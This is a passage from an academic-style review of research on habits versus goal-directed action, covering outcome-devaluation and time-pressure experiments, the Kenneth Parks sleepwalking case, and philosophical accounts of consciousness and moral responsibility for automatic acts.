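The point about motives is a serious problem for experiments that make one food less attractive and treat everything people still do for it as habit. It is less convincing for slips, since the woman who parked outside her old house got nothing she wanted there. A single-process theory could still explain her mistake if her intention to "drive home" was too vague to exclude the old route. This explanation is close to Reason's idea of under-specification.

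Evidence from brain damage is harder to explain with a single process. According to Daw and colleagues, rats with damage to the dopamine supply of the dorsolateral striatum stay sensitive to devaluation even after long training, while damage to parts of the prefrontal cortex makes even moderately trained rats insensitive. Hommel and Wiers respond that the brain probably stores information about different motives in different places, so separate regions need not mean separate kinds of control. That could explain why different regions are active, but it explains less well why damage in one place preserves the ability to adjust to a changed result and damage in another removes it.

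However, the systems involved may differ from those in the original theory. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* reports that a person who plans with a mistaken model of a laboratory task can easily look like someone who combines planning with stored values. Some apparent habits may therefore be plans based on false beliefs.

### Whether habits depend on goals

A related dispute is whether a habit needs a goal to trigger it. The psychologists Arie Kruglanski and Ewa Szumowska hold that all human action is goal-driven. In their example, a professor walks to the entrance he has used for years, although he knows that builders have closed it. In their view, a leftover goal of using the old entrance overrides his goal of using the new one.

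Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) reply in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* that familiar sights on the campus directly triggered the professor's walk along the old path, and that he began to pursue a goal when he found the door blocked. They accept that habits often serve goals. Someone who fastens her seatbelt out of habit is safer for it, but she need not think of safety, even unconsciously, each time she reaches for the belt. They also point out that a goal can usually be met in several ways, whereas a habit brings one particular response to mind. A person who wants comfort food, for example, might choose pizza, fried chicken or pie.

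Wood, Mazar and Neal object mainly that the opposing view is impossible to refute. In one of their examples, cinema-goers with a strong popcorn habit ate popcorn even when it was stale and they disliked it. The psychologist Jan De Houwer suggested that these people might value eating popcorn as part of going to the cinema. Wood, Mazar and Neal answer that people who valued the stale popcorn would probably have said they liked it more, and that a critic can always propose another goal that nobody measured. The first answer is not decisive, since someone can enjoy the ritual and dislike the taste, but the second is stronger. The professor's leftover goal would have to be to use that one entrance, because a general goal of getting to his office would have taken him to the open door. A goal that specific, which he would disown as soon as he thought about it, is hard to distinguish from a habit.

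If researchers call an action a habit only when it persists regardless of its result, no evidence could show that habits respond to results. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (Eder and Dignath, 2019) reviews experiments in which a cue associated with a reward prompts people or animals to act. Mildly devaluing the reward, such as by letting them eat their fill, did not affect this tendency, but devaluing it strongly and completely substantially disrupted it. The tendency may depend on the reward's value, or a separate control process may restrain it when enough is at stake. Wood, Mazar and Neal therefore rely on more than devaluation, citing evidence that new surroundings disrupt habits but leave goal pursuit largely intact, while fatigue and time pressure do the reverse.

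The professor's walk to the closed door conflicts with his goals on either account, since he would put getting into the building first.

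## Experiments on habits that ignore current goals

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed the outcome devaluation test with rats in the early 1980s. It later became the standard test for habits in people too, but the human results have been much less consistent.

### The test in rats

*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual procedure. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then takes the rat away from the lever and makes the pellets unattractive, by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it feel sick after eating them. When the rat returns to the lever, it can press as before, but no pellets arrive.

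Experimenters withhold the pellets during the test because the rat might otherwise learn that pressing now leads to something unpleasant and gradually stop. Without pellets, the rat has a reason to press less only if it knows that the lever produces them and takes into account that it no longer wants them.

A rat that keeps pressing after long training may have a strong habit, or it may just be bad at using what it knows about the food. Experiments therefore need to compare it with rats that have had less training. If rats that differ only in how much they have practised also differ in how long they persist, practice is the likely cause. The effect of training length is not fully reliable even in rodents, and Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, cite several recent studies that had trouble reproducing it.

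### Three days of practice

Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009), in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, were the first to report this effect of practice in people. Their participants lay in a brain scanner and could press a key as often as they liked while an abstract pattern was on the screen. They could earn M&M's during one pattern and corn chips during another, and a reward became available about every ten seconds. Sixteen people trained for one day and 15 for three. Each then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant and went back to the task, which now gave no rewards. The one-day group pressed less for the snack they had filled up on, but the three-day group kept pressing for it.

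Between 2011 and 2016, de Wit and colleagues tried five times to show that practice strengthens habits in people, and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 Cambridge students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. One group practised twice with each warning signal and the other 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, so there was no longer any reason to press the pedal on that side. The students with more practice were no more likely to keep pressing it than those with less.

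The last two attempts copied the 2009 experiment closely, but without the scanner. The original result suggested that 16 people should be enough to detect the effect, but the team tested 64 in New York and 51 in Amsterdam. In New York, the three-day group pressed the keys 8,642 times on average during training, and the one-day group 1,897 times. Both groups then cut their pressing for the unwanted snack by similar amounts. In each city, the results were about four times as likely if longer training made no difference than if it did.

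In a small change that may have mattered, the replication teams told participants every day that they need not press if they wanted no more of a snack. Tricomi and colleagues said this only on the first day, so their three-day group last heard it two days before the test, while their one-day group heard it on the day of the test. The original difference between the groups might therefore partly reflect how well people remembered the instructions.

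Eva Pool and colleagues (2022) ran the experiment at several laboratories, and Rani Gera and colleagues (2023) repeated it in a scanner, whose noise and stress might have helped to produce the original result. Neither team found that longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation. But when they sorted participants by how much their behaviour had changed, both found that most people in both training groups had hardly adjusted. They concluded that the task creates habits within a single day, so two more days of training can add little.

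### Rewards that people still wanted

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suggest a simpler explanation in *The evaluation of devaluation*, which is that many of these people still wanted the snack. Participants knew they wouldn't have to eat what they earned, and might have been saving it for later. Some may have stopped eating before they were full because they didn't want to look greedy, and others may have pressed the key out of boredom. Smokers in another experiment kept working for cigarettes after smoking as much as they wanted, presumably because they knew they would want more in a few hours. In all these cases the person is still acting for a result, so the behavior isn't habit in the relevant sense.

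To make the devaluation harder to misunderstand, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money. They trained 107 students at the University of Málaga to press keys for pictures of diamonds and gold bars, which added to a payment of up to €15. Of these students, 55 trained for one day and 52 for three. They then read that, because of a crisis, one of the two rewards, such as gold, would now reduce their money. Longer training again had no effect on how much people cut their pressing for the devalued reward relative to the other.

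This time most participants adjusted clearly. The researchers used Pool and Gera's method to sort them, and 71 of the 107 fell into the group that was sensitive to the change. That group included 77% of the people who trained for three days but only 56% of those who trained for one. If the task had created habits on the first day, more practice should not have made people more flexible. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues think the extra practice helped participants understand the task and the new instructions.

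The sorting method also exaggerates habit. It classifies people by how much their pressing drops, and someone who seldom pressed during training can show only a small drop. Some students labelled insensitive never pressed for the devalued reward during the test.

Students who found the devalued reward less unpleasant also changed their behaviour less. The correlation between how well the devaluation had worked and how much people adjusted was 0.32. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the earlier data and found correlations of 0.20 in Pool's and 0.28 in Gera's. The adjustment was related to how much less people liked the devalued snack, compared with the other one, after eating it, but how much their hunger had fallen made no clear difference.

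These correlations are too small to account for all the participants who kept pressing, although a quick rating of a snack is a crude measure of how much somebody wants it. The Málaga experiment had no comparison group that worked for food, so part of its result may come from the difference between being full and being told about a loss. The experiment still undermines the claim that one day of key pressing is enough to give most people a habit. It also gives experimenters a reason to check that the reward has lost its value for each participant.

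### Changing what the response does

Researchers can also leave the reward as attractive as before and change the link between the response and the reward. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, trained people to press a key when they saw a geometric shape. During training, a press earned coins 60% of the time and not pressing earned nothing. In the test, a press still paid off 60% of the time, but each second without a press now paid off 90% of the time. Psychologists describe such a link by subtracting one probability from the other:

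ΔP = P(reward | press) − P(reward | no press)

ΔP therefore went from 0.6 to −0.3, and anyone who kept pressing lost money by it.

The team ran three preregistered experiments, with 50, 57 and 147 people. Everyone trained over three days and practised about four times as much on one shape as on another. In the largest experiment, people pressed in 91% of the available seconds during training. In the test, this fell to 40% for the well-practised shape and 38% for the other. In one analysis of the first experiment, people appeared slower to give up the well-practised response, but this difference disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with nearly three times as many people.

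Here too, some individuals carried on as before, but they tended to be the ones who still believed that pressing helped, which makes their behaviour a mistake about the facts rather than a habit. Molinero and colleagues raise a related doubt about research on obsessive-compulsive disorder. In a study by Vaghi and colleagues, patients pressed more than other people did after the link between pressing and reward had weakened. But pressing carried no penalty and still slightly improved their chances of reward, so it was sensible.

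### Half a second to respond

Many of these failures may have occurred because most of the tests gave people enough time to override any habit they had formed. Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues (2019) therefore limited how long people had to respond in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*.

In *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure*, Frölich, Esmeyer and colleagues (2023) taught participants to press one of four keys for each of four symbols. One group practised for 4,000 trials over four days, and the other for about 40 trials, just long enough to learn the keys. The experimenters then swapped the keys for two of the symbols, and both groups learned the new arrangement. In the test, participants heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key on the fourth. The symbol appeared at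 an unpredictable moment before the fourth tone, so the experimenters controlled how long each person had to prepare.

When people had only 300 to 600 milliseconds to respond, those who had practiced a lot pressed the old key more often than those who had practiced little. With more than 600 milliseconds, the two groups did equally well. Long practice had left a tendency to prepare the old response, but people could replace that response if they had slightly more time. Several other teams have since found the same dependence on time.

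David Luque and colleagues found subtler signs of a similar conflict. After three days of training, people who had to respond within half a second usually still avoided the devalued result, but switching to the right response slowed them down, and more practice made the delay longer. With four seconds to respond, the extra delay disappeared. But a moderate deadline is not enough to bring out habits. When de Wit and colleagues in Amsterdam added a quick test that showed each pattern for 0.8 seconds, people pressed about 22 times out of 27 for the snack they wanted and fewer than three times for the other.

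Hardwick and colleagues had changed which key was correct instead of making a reward worthless, so it was unclear whether time pressure would also reveal habits in a devaluation test. Rafei and colleagues tested this by giving two groups, of 29 and 28 people, the same training of 1,440 trials over six days. Participants played a character called Sam who volunteers for four organisations, each shown as a coloured building. They learned whether to phone each one or cycle there, and a correct choice earned points and a picture of either a face or a landscape. In the test, they had to respond when a tone sounded, which gave them between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare.

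For the group of 28, two of the organisations now required the opposite response. With the least time to prepare, people were right on 89% of trials with buildings whose correct response was unchanged, but on 64% with those whose correct response had changed. With the most time, they made the old response 28 percentage points less often. This agrees with the 2019 result.

The other group learned that Sam had become bored with, say, landscapes, and that they should not respond to the buildings that led to landscapes. This group made the old response slightly more often when they had more time, by up to seven percentage points, although Rafei and colleagues had expected them to make it most often when rushed. Much of this increase came from two people who had apparently done the opposite of what they were told. Without them, only one of the three longer time ranges still differed significantly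 from the shortest.

There is a further problem with the raw count. When a building appeared very late, people often didn't respond at all, even to get something Sam still wanted. A rushed person who avoids the old response may therefore just be hesitating. Rafei and colleagues corrected for this with an index:

Habit Index = 1 − (P(press | wanted) − P(press | unwanted))

Someone who always presses for the wanted result and never for the unwanted one scores 0 on the index, and someone who presses equally often for both scores 1. With the least time, people pressed on about 78% of trials with the wanted result and 17% of trials with the unwanted one, for an index just under 0.4. With the most time, they pressed on about 84% and 17%, for an index just over 0.3. By this measure, people showed slightly less habit when they had more time, as the researchers had predicted.

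But nearly all of this improvement came from trials where people were supposed to press, and they got no better at holding back when they weren't. The raw count rose even though people pressed about equally often for the unwanted result, because it included only presses of the practised key, and people with more time were less likely to hit the wrong key. The index is a fairer comparison than the raw count, but weak evidence that time helps people suppress a habit. The equivalent index for the reassigned responses fell much further, from 0.5 to 0.1.

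Practice may have more effect on which response people prepare than on whether they respond. If so, tests that only ask people to stop would miss much of the effect. That would help explain the null results with snacks, money and coins, since those tests all asked people to hold back. Rafei and colleagues' study can't settle this, because without a group that had little training, it can't show that practice caused the errors. It also offered only two responses, so a random error on a changed building looked the same as a habitual one.

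Forgetting also played a part. Over the six days of training, people's knowledge of which building led to which picture fell from 93% to 79%. They earned points for the right response whichever picture followed, so they had little reason to remember the pictures. Those who remembered less tended to look more habitual, even though everyone had a refresher before the test.

### Letting control lapse

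People rarely have to respond on a tone outside a laboratory, so Oh and Collins (2025), in *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, tried to make people relax their control without rushing them. Participants steered a cartoon figure through a small maze by pressing the right key at each of three steps. They practised with an orange figure for either 200 or 600 trials, then learned to steer a blue one, for which two of the keys were swapped. The test mixed orange and blue trials in random order and showed the colour only at the first step, so people had to remember which figure they were steering, much as Norman had to remember the fish shop while he drove. At the last step they had three seconds and could press as often as they liked, which let them correct their mistakes.

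Oh and Collins counted how often people pressed the orange figure's key for the blue figure and vice versa, and subtracted an allowance for random errors. In the version they analysed most fully, with 92 people, those with 600 trials of practice were more biased towards the orange keys in their early presses. Most of this difference had gone by the last second. The two groups were equally accurate overall, so the longer training had not simply tired people out.

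When Oh and Collins allowed only one press per trial, the effect of practice was no longer reliable. They had expected this, because people take more care when they can't correct an error. A version that tested the same people after 200 trials and again after 600 didn't show the effect either. The researchers also had to exclude about 30% of participants from the main version and about half from another, often because they had not learned the second set of keys or had pressed keys indiscriminately. Lapses of control are hard to study because a task that makes people careless enough to slip will also make some of them stop trying.

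### Stale popcorn

In the best-known experiment from everyday life, David Neal and colleagues (2011) gave cinema-goers fresh or week-old popcorn to eat during a film. Those with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate about as much of the stale popcorn as of the fresh, while those with a weak habit ate less if they didn't like it. A strong cinema habit did not lead people to eat stale popcorn when they watched videos in a meeting room. In a second experiment, some cinema-goers had to eat with their non-dominant hand, and even those with strong habits then ate less of the stale popcorn.

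The experimenters did not train these habits, so people with strong and weak ones may have differed in other ways, and de Wit and colleagues warn that people have only a limited ability to report on their own habits. The effects of the room and the hand are more persuasive. A person's general fondness for popcorn should not depend on which hand she uses, but an unfamiliar movement makes it harder to eat without noticing. Finishing a box of stale popcorn also does almost no harm, so we can't tell from this result whether she would have carried on if it had been making her ill.

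*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) describes an attempt to train habits in daily life with a phone game. Longer training made players less sensitive to devaluation, an effect that most laboratory experiments had failed to show. But the more engaged players, who had practised more and earned more rewards, were more likely to adjust to devaluation. Repetition may therefore produce inflexible behaviour mainly in people who have stopped paying much attention.

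### Days of practice and years of habit

In most of these experiments, people overrode a practised response if they knew what had changed and had more than about half a second to prepare. They failed most often in the first moments after the cue. This is good evidence that people can usually override a practised response when they are thinking about what has changed.

But the experimenters made it easy for people to keep their current goals in mind. They usually announced the change just before the test, often checked that people had understood it, and gave them nothing else to do. The woman who drove to her old house knew her new address and had the whole journey to correct her mistake, but she didn't because she was thinking about a meeting. The time-pressure experiments show how quickly people can replace an old response when they are trying to, but don't measure how often they forget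 to try.

Training in a laboratory is also short. Everyday habits take about two months to form on average, and even the fastest person in a diary study cited by de Wit and colleagues needed 18 days, three times as long as Rafei and colleagues' training. But the training's 1,440 trials are as many repetitions as a once-a-day routine provides in nearly four years. Nobody knows whether a thousand repetitions in a week have the same effect as a thousand spread over several years, in different moods and with other things to think about. Hardwick and colleagues extended the training to 20 days, but according to Molinero and colleagues, this made the habit little more visible than four days had.

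Old habits seem harder to change in some respects. *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* (2020) discusses experiments by Webb and colleagues in which people made a plan of the form "if X happens, I will do Y". Such plans disrupted a response practised for five days in the laboratory, but they did not break unwanted smoking habits. The comparison is only suggestive, since smokers also have to deal with nicotine.

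Yue Du and Adrian Haith (2025) studied whether practice makes a response harder to withhold. They found this effect only with associations that people had learned long before the experiment, such as A with 1 and B with 2. Years of use are the obvious explanation, but this is hard to test because experimenters can't assign some people to learn the alphabet in childhood and others to learn it just before the experiment.

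## Sleepwalking, consciousness and responsibility for automatic acts

In the habit experiments, most people could override a practised response if they had about half a second to prepare, but Kenneth Parks apparently could not have stopped himself however long he had. He fell asleep in front of the television at his home in Pickering, Ontario, and early on 24 May 1987 he got up, dressed, drove 23 kilometres to his parents-in-law's house and let himself in with a key he had brought. He choked his father-in-law unconscious and stabbed his mother-in-law to death. Then he drove to a police station and said he thought he might have killed some people.

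King and Carruthers (2022) write in *Responsibility and Consciousness* that Parks apparently noticed the severe wounds to his hands only when he got to the police station. His memory of the night was patchy. He had a history of disordered sleep, was under extreme stress and had always got on well with his in-laws. The expert witnesses agreed that he had been sleepwalking, the jury acquitted him, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the acquittal in 1992.

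The appeal concerned what kind of automatism this was. *The Ontario Court of Appeal Takes a New Look at Automatism* explains that the Supreme Court had earlier distinguished between automatism caused by a disease of the mind and a passing state with a specific external cause. The first allows only an insanity plea, while the second entitles the accused to an outright acquittal. Sleepwalking fits neither description well, because it is temporary but has an internal cause. In *R. v. Parks*, Spitz and Grant (1993) thought the judges failed to clarify the test.

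Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio use Parks's case to show that losing direct conscious control can have very bad consequences. The case seems to fit their first exception, since the scripts he followed that night conflicted with nearly everything he cared about. But Parks had also lost overall control, so his case is not evidence against giving up only direct control. He was more like a drone without a stop button than like the corridor lights, and he had not chosen to delegate anything.

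### Why consciousness might keep scripts in line

A sleepwalker can still act on wants and beliefs. Parks presumably wanted to get into the house and believed his key would open the door. Robert Schopp argued in 1991 that such a person is not responsible because he is unaware of how the act conflicts with his other desires, his moral beliefs and his view of himself. The sleepwalker's wants and beliefs may cause the act, but not in the way they ordinarily do.

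Levy and Bayne find Schopp's account promising, but object that there is no single ordinary way of acting. An experienced driver on a familiar road doesn't compare each turn with her moral beliefs either, yet we would blame her for hitting a cyclist. So Schopp needs to explain why automatism excuses people when mere automaticity usually does not.

Levy and Bayne first consider whether the difference is deliberation, but reject this because people can deserve praise or blame for acts they had no time to think about, like Tim's swerve to avoid the child. They then consider character, since Parks had no history of violence and the attack seems entirely out of character. But we would also excuse a sleepwalker who was violent when awake. Levy and Bayne infer that acting out of character is evidence that the person lacked control, not an excuse in itself.

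Some kind of control was clearly present, because Parks drove 23 kilometres without crashing. Levy and Bayne therefore distinguish a person's control over her actions from control exercised by mechanisms within her. For example, people can follow a target's unexpected movement with a hand before they are aware of the movement. Without consciousness, practised scripts guide behaviour piece by piece, and the person cannot veto an impulse. Levy and Bayne conclude that responsibility requires a kind of control that expresses the agent's character, and that sleepwalkers lack it.

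Ten years later, in *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014), Levy gave a fuller account of how consciousness provides this control. He relies on the *global workspace* theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many of its systems at once, including those for planning, speech, memory and emotion. An agent can then check a plan against her other beliefs and values. If the woman who moved house had consciously thought of her new address at the junction, the thought could have affected her plans for the evening, her memory of the other road and her choice of lane. Without that thought, the sight of the junction was enough to start the old script.

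Levy concludes that people are morally responsible for an action only if they are conscious of some of the facts that make it good or bad. Caruso (2015), in *If Consciousness is Necessary for Moral Responsibility, then People are Less Responsible*, quotes his explanation that Parks did not know he was stabbing an innocent person or that she was begging him to stop. Garrett (2014), in a review of *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*, writes that Levy analyses the attack as a series of learned action scripts. The behaviour was complex but inflexible, since Parks did not respond to his mother-in-law's cries.

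To be conscious of a fact in Levy's sense, a person need not be thinking about it at that moment, but she must be able to recall it easily, and it must be guiding what she does. In one of Levy's examples, a woman forgets her wedding anniversary and arranges to meet friends that evening. She puts on the necklace her husband gave her on their first anniversary because, without realising it, she knows what day it is. The knowledge guides her choice of necklace, but she can't easily recall it, so Levy doesn't hold her responsible for forgetting. The driver, by contrast, could easily have recalled her new address, but it wasn't guiding her driving.

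### Objections to Levy's account

Levy's view has uncomfortable consequences for blaming people for prejudice. In a 2005 experiment by Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen, people rated a man and a woman for the job of police chief. One candidate was streetwise and the other well educated. Participants rated the man as better qualified whether he was the streetwise candidate or the educated one, and seem to have convinced themselves that the job needed whichever strength he had. Levy thinks they are not to blame for the sexism, because they were unaware of it and could not check it against their values.

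Timmerman and Clancy (2015), in *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility, by Neil Levy*, reply that it may be enough that a person could become conscious of an attitude. If he cared enough about equality, he would have examined his hiring preference and changed it. Since he hasn't, the preference may be consistent with his other attitudes. This is plausible for someone who has had many chances to notice a pattern in his hiring, but less so for someone making his first hire.

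Garrett questions Levy's distinction between attitudes that belong to the person and states that belong only to part of her mind. Garrett isn't conscious of digesting his dinner, but he is still the one digesting it, so he sees no reason why his unconscious attitudes shouldn't also be his. He suspects Levy of assuming what he needs to prove.

Caruso accepts Levy's principle but argues that it excuses more people than Levy allows. He cites an experiment by John Bargh and colleagues in which people unscrambled sentences and then had to report to an experimenter who was busy talking. Of those whose sentences contained words about rudeness, 67% interrupted, compared with 38% of a control group and 16% of those who had read words about politeness. Levy holds people responsible in such cases because they can still be conscious of the moral significance of their actions. Caruso replies that they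 may have had an innocent reason in mind and not seen the interruption as rude. The example is as shaky as other priming results, but his question about how far Levy's excuse extends doesn't depend on it.

These objections are stronger against Levy's conclusion about blame than against his account of what consciousness does. One can agree that conscious thought lets people compare an action with their values, and still blame some people for not making the comparison.

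### Why an obstacle helps the driver but not the sleepwalker

Levy and Bayne think that someone driving automatically is still monitoring the road indirectly, so an obstacle brings them back to conscious control. They think an obstacle doesn't do this for a sleepwalker.

King and Carruthers describe a mechanism that could do this monitoring. They say the brain has a *relevance network*, separate from the attention people direct on purpose, which compares unattended sights, sounds and memories with the person's standing goals and values. Anything that seems important enough takes over attention and becomes conscious. This is how someone deep in conversation at a party can hear her own name from across the room. A diversion sign can interrupt a driver's thoughts about a meeting in the same way.

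Sleepwalking happens in the deepest stages of non-REM sleep. Studies of sleepwalkers have found activity in pathways that control movement, while the prefrontal areas used in making decisions, and most of the networks that evaluate events, are inactive. The amygdala, which responds to threats, can remain active. King and Carruthers therefore think Parks is excused because the processes that caused his actions bypassed his values and his capacity to decide, both of which sleep had shut down, and not simply because those processes were unconscious. Nobody recorded his brain activity that night, so this account of it is inferred from other sleepwalkers.

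An obstacle may even make a sleepwalker dangerous. Levy and Bayne cite a suggestion from the 1994 medical report on Parks that violence in automatism may begin when something blocks an essentially pre-programmed action. A locked door or a person in the way would make a distracted driver think again, but a sleepwalker might respond with force.

*Automaticity, consciousness and moral responsibility* draws the line elsewhere, arguing that people who act automatically can program in advance when the behaviour will start and stop. For example, the woman could have decided before leaving work to take the other road at the junction. Parks could not do this once he was asleep. But someone who knows he sleepwalks can give his car keys to somebody else at bedtime, so he may have some overall control before he falls asleep, even if he has none afterwards.

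### Control without consciousness

The philosophers Christopher Suhler and Patricia Churchland argued in 2009 that people often exercise control nonconsciously, and that such control can be "every bit as genuine as the conscious variety". Shepherd (2015), in *Conscious Control over Action*, reviews evidence that might support this view, including the case of a patient called DF. Because of brain damage, she cannot consciously recognise the angle of a slot, but she turns her wrist correctly when asked to post a letter through it.

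People with healthy vision show a similar split. When small circles surround one of two identical circles and large circles surround the other, the first looks larger. Yet when people reach for the identical circles, they open their fingers to fit the true size. The visual information that guides the hand may therefore differ from what the person consciously sees.

Shepherd replies that few people thought they consciously adjusted their grip by the millimetre. He distinguishes the *implementation* of an action, such as shaping the hand, from its *executive* side, which includes filling in, monitoring and revising the plan. A swordsman has to lunge and duck, but also to notice that his strategy is failing, or that he should give up the fight and protect a bystander. Shepherd thinks consciousness can contribute to both sides. In his view, a conscious state contributes if it brings behaviour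 closer to what the agent intends than it would have been in similar circumstances without that state.

Shepherd cites a study by Samuel Vine and colleagues to show that skilled people still need this kind of control. Experienced golfers attempted five-foot putts until they missed, holing 23 on average. They kept their gaze fixed for more than 800 milliseconds during successful strokes, but for only 560 on the miss. After they struck the ball, they held their gaze for another 400 milliseconds on successful putts, but for less than 100 on the miss. Shepherd interprets the misses as lapses of visual attention and suspects that golfers direct this attention consciously, but he admits that nonconscious processes might direct it instead.

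This is compatible with Beilock's finding that experts putt worse when they concentrate on their swing, since attention to the ball may help a golfer even if attention to her arms does not. In another study that Shepherd cites, people hit a ball towards a target that was part of a visual illusion. When the researchers changed the illusion after the stroke had begun, people hit the ball with a different force. What people consciously see may therefore matter more when the situation changes partway through an action.

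The woman who drove to the old house kept to her lane with little conscious help, so Suhler and Churchland could be right about the steering. But a conscious thought of the flat would have brought the journey much closer to what she intended, so Shepherd could be right about the destination.

### What does the correcting

Parks lost both consciousness and the capacity to intervene, so we can't determine from his case which of them normally keeps routines from conflicting with a person's goals. Other conditions separate the two. A patient with anarchic hand syndrome may know that she doesn't want the cup her hand is reaching for, but knowing this doesn't stop the hand. In automatic writing, people don't feel that they are moving the pen, but their intentions still influence what they write, so a person can have some control over an action without feeling in control of it.

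The woman driving to her old house had the opposite problem to the patient's. She could have turned round at any moment, but nothing prompted her to. An agent must be able to intervene to correct a routine, but that ability has no effect until she, or some process within her, detects that something is wrong.

That detection need not be conscious. If King and Carruthers are right, an unconscious process selects which facts receive attention. Sometimes the whole correction may happen with hardly any awareness, as when Tim swerves. But drivers' reflexes and training prepare them for dangers like a child in the road, whereas the woman had no practised response to having moved house. To correct herself, she had to connect the junction with her new address and her plans for the evening, and Levy thinks that combining information in this way requires consciousness.

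King and Carruthers accept part of this. They say conscious reflection draws on a wider range of a person's beliefs and values than a spontaneous decision does. So nonconscious control is probably enough for problems a routine has been trained to handle, while a change of aim usually has to become conscious before the agent acts on it. Even then, the values she consults may be worse than her habits, as Huck Finn's were.

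### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

If the agent could not have stopped herself at the time, we might still blame her for an earlier choice. Philosophers call this *tracing*. Suppose a British driver knows that he drifts to the left when he is tired, but sets off across France after a sleepless night. He may not notice when he drifts, but he had a chance to prevent it. The political leader who approved drones without a stop button could be responsible for the same reason.

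Levy and Bayne accept that tracing explains responsibility for recklessly formed habits but deny that it does so for automatic acts in general. Tim's swerve may be hardwired, in which case he never chose to acquire it, yet he still seems to deserve praise. They also discuss Neil, who pockets a stranger's fifty-dollar bill before thinking. We could blame him for not stopping to think, but we also blame him for taking the money, and tracing doesn't explain that.

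King and Carruthers add two difficulties. First, the earlier failure may also have been unconscious. If someone forgets a friend's birthday because she didn't put it in her calendar, she may have forgotten to do that too. We would have to keep going back until we found a conscious choice, and there may not be one. Second, the earlier choice is often much less serious than its result. In an example from the philosopher George Sher, someone takes a dog along on errands on a hot day and then forgets it in the car. Forgetting the dog is worse than deciding to bring it, so the decision can't account for all the blame.

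The law faces a similar difficulty with drugs. In *R. v. Sullivan* (2022), the Supreme Court of Canada considered the cases of two men who had committed violent acts while extremely intoxicated by drugs they had taken voluntarily. Both said they had been in a state of automatism. The court upheld one man's acquittals and an order for a new trial for the other. We could trace blame for the violence to each man's earlier choice to take drugs, but that is different from choosing to attack someone.

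### Blame for slips

Slips challenge the idea that blame requires either a bad motive or a bad earlier choice. In *No Excuses* (2015), Amaya and the philosopher John Doris argued that people sometimes break moral rules through mistakes of performance, and that it often seems reasonable to hold them responsible. A person may lack an excuse even if the mistake reveals no moral defect. On this view, someone who forgets a promise to a friend can owe an apology even if she cares about the friend and took ordinary precautions.

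That seems right about apologies, but it is less clear that she deserves punishment. Criminal law usually distinguishes *recklessness*, in which a person knows of a serious risk and disregards it, from *negligence*, in which the person should have known of the risk but didn't. Mehserle's conviction, for instance, required only criminal negligence. King and Carruthers propose an intermediate case, in which knowledge of the risk becomes active in the mind but seems too unimportant to attract attention. They think a person in this case is more culpable than one whose knowledge was never activated, but a court would struggle to tell the two apart.

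The hardest case is a parent who forgets a child in a car. Levy and Bayne mention a young father who meant to drop his infant daughter off at childcare but forgot and went to work. She died in the car park. They think that we blame him much less than someone who meant harm, but that we do not excuse him completely. Levy's later theory suggests excusing him for the forgetting itself, since he was not conscious that she was in danger.

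King and Carruthers say it is implausible that such parents don't care about their children, given their grief when they discover what has happened. But they suggest that the father's keys may have unconsciously reminded him that his daughter was still in the car, while his attention stayed on a meeting he was late for. In that case, they say, he may not have had proper concern for her at that moment. They add that if he had no thought of the danger, even unconsciously, his inattention would not show a lack of concern, and that we usually can't know which happened.

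Even if the thought was activated, we have only weak grounds for inferring that the father lacked concern. A process that selects what to notice can make mistakes about the things a person values most, especially when the drive is familiar and the child is silent. Amaya and Doris's view would allow us to hold the father responsible without supposing that he loved her any less. Tracing may not establish his responsibility, because a parent who has never forgotten his child may have had no reason to think that he could.

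## When direct conscious control is worth its cost

A parent who has realised that he could forget his child in the car can decide in advance when to pay attention. He can't attend to everything he does, so he needs some way of picking out the occasions that matter. Norman and Shallice (1980), in *Attention to Action*, a paper better known in its revised 1986 version, listed five kinds of task that seem to need a lot of deliberate attention:

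- planning or making a decision, because no existing routine is enough to reach the goal
- troubleshooting, which is planning applied to an action that has already gone wrong
- carrying out a new or poorly learned sequence, because the person has not yet developed a routine or linked it to the right cues
- doing something dangerous or technically difficult, because an error would be costly
- overcoming a strong habit or resisting temptation, because the usual act may otherwise win

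Bermúdez and Felletti mention an example of the last kind, in which Soviet soldiers landed in Cuba on a secret mission and marched away from the plane in perfect formation.

### A supervisor above the routines

Norman and Shallice based their list on a theory of how people select routines. The theory uses schemas, the stored units that also appear in Norman's account of slips. A schema is dormant until something activates it, and it takes control of behaviour when its activation passes a threshold.

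Several schemas are usually active at once, and some would conflict. Norman and Shallice propose that these schemas inhibit one another until one is selected, a process they call *contention scheduling*. It needs no attention and works well for familiar tasks.

A *supervisory attentional mechanism* above this process can monitor what the person is doing and raise or lower the activation of particular schemas, but it can't select a schema directly. Suppose that the sight of the junction and eight years of practice give the woman's old turn an activation of 6, while the turn to the flat has only 3 and the threshold is 5. If she thinks about the flat, the mechanism might raise the new turn to 7 and lower the old one to 4, so she takes the new turn. But these changes last only as long as her attention does. If she starts thinking about her meeting before she reaches the junction, the values return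 to 6 and 3, and she takes the old turn.

One of the two authors had a similar lapse at dinner. He had decided not to take another bite of a rich dessert, but his attention wandered briefly and he ate the cake.

On this theory, people need attention mainly when they start or stop an action. A selected schema keeps running until it reaches its goal, something blocks it or the person switches it off. Norman and Shallice cite experiments in which people making a movement responded more slowly to a signal at its start or end than in the middle. This suggests that preventing a slip takes only brief attention. The woman needed to think about the flat only as she approached the junction, not for the whole journey.

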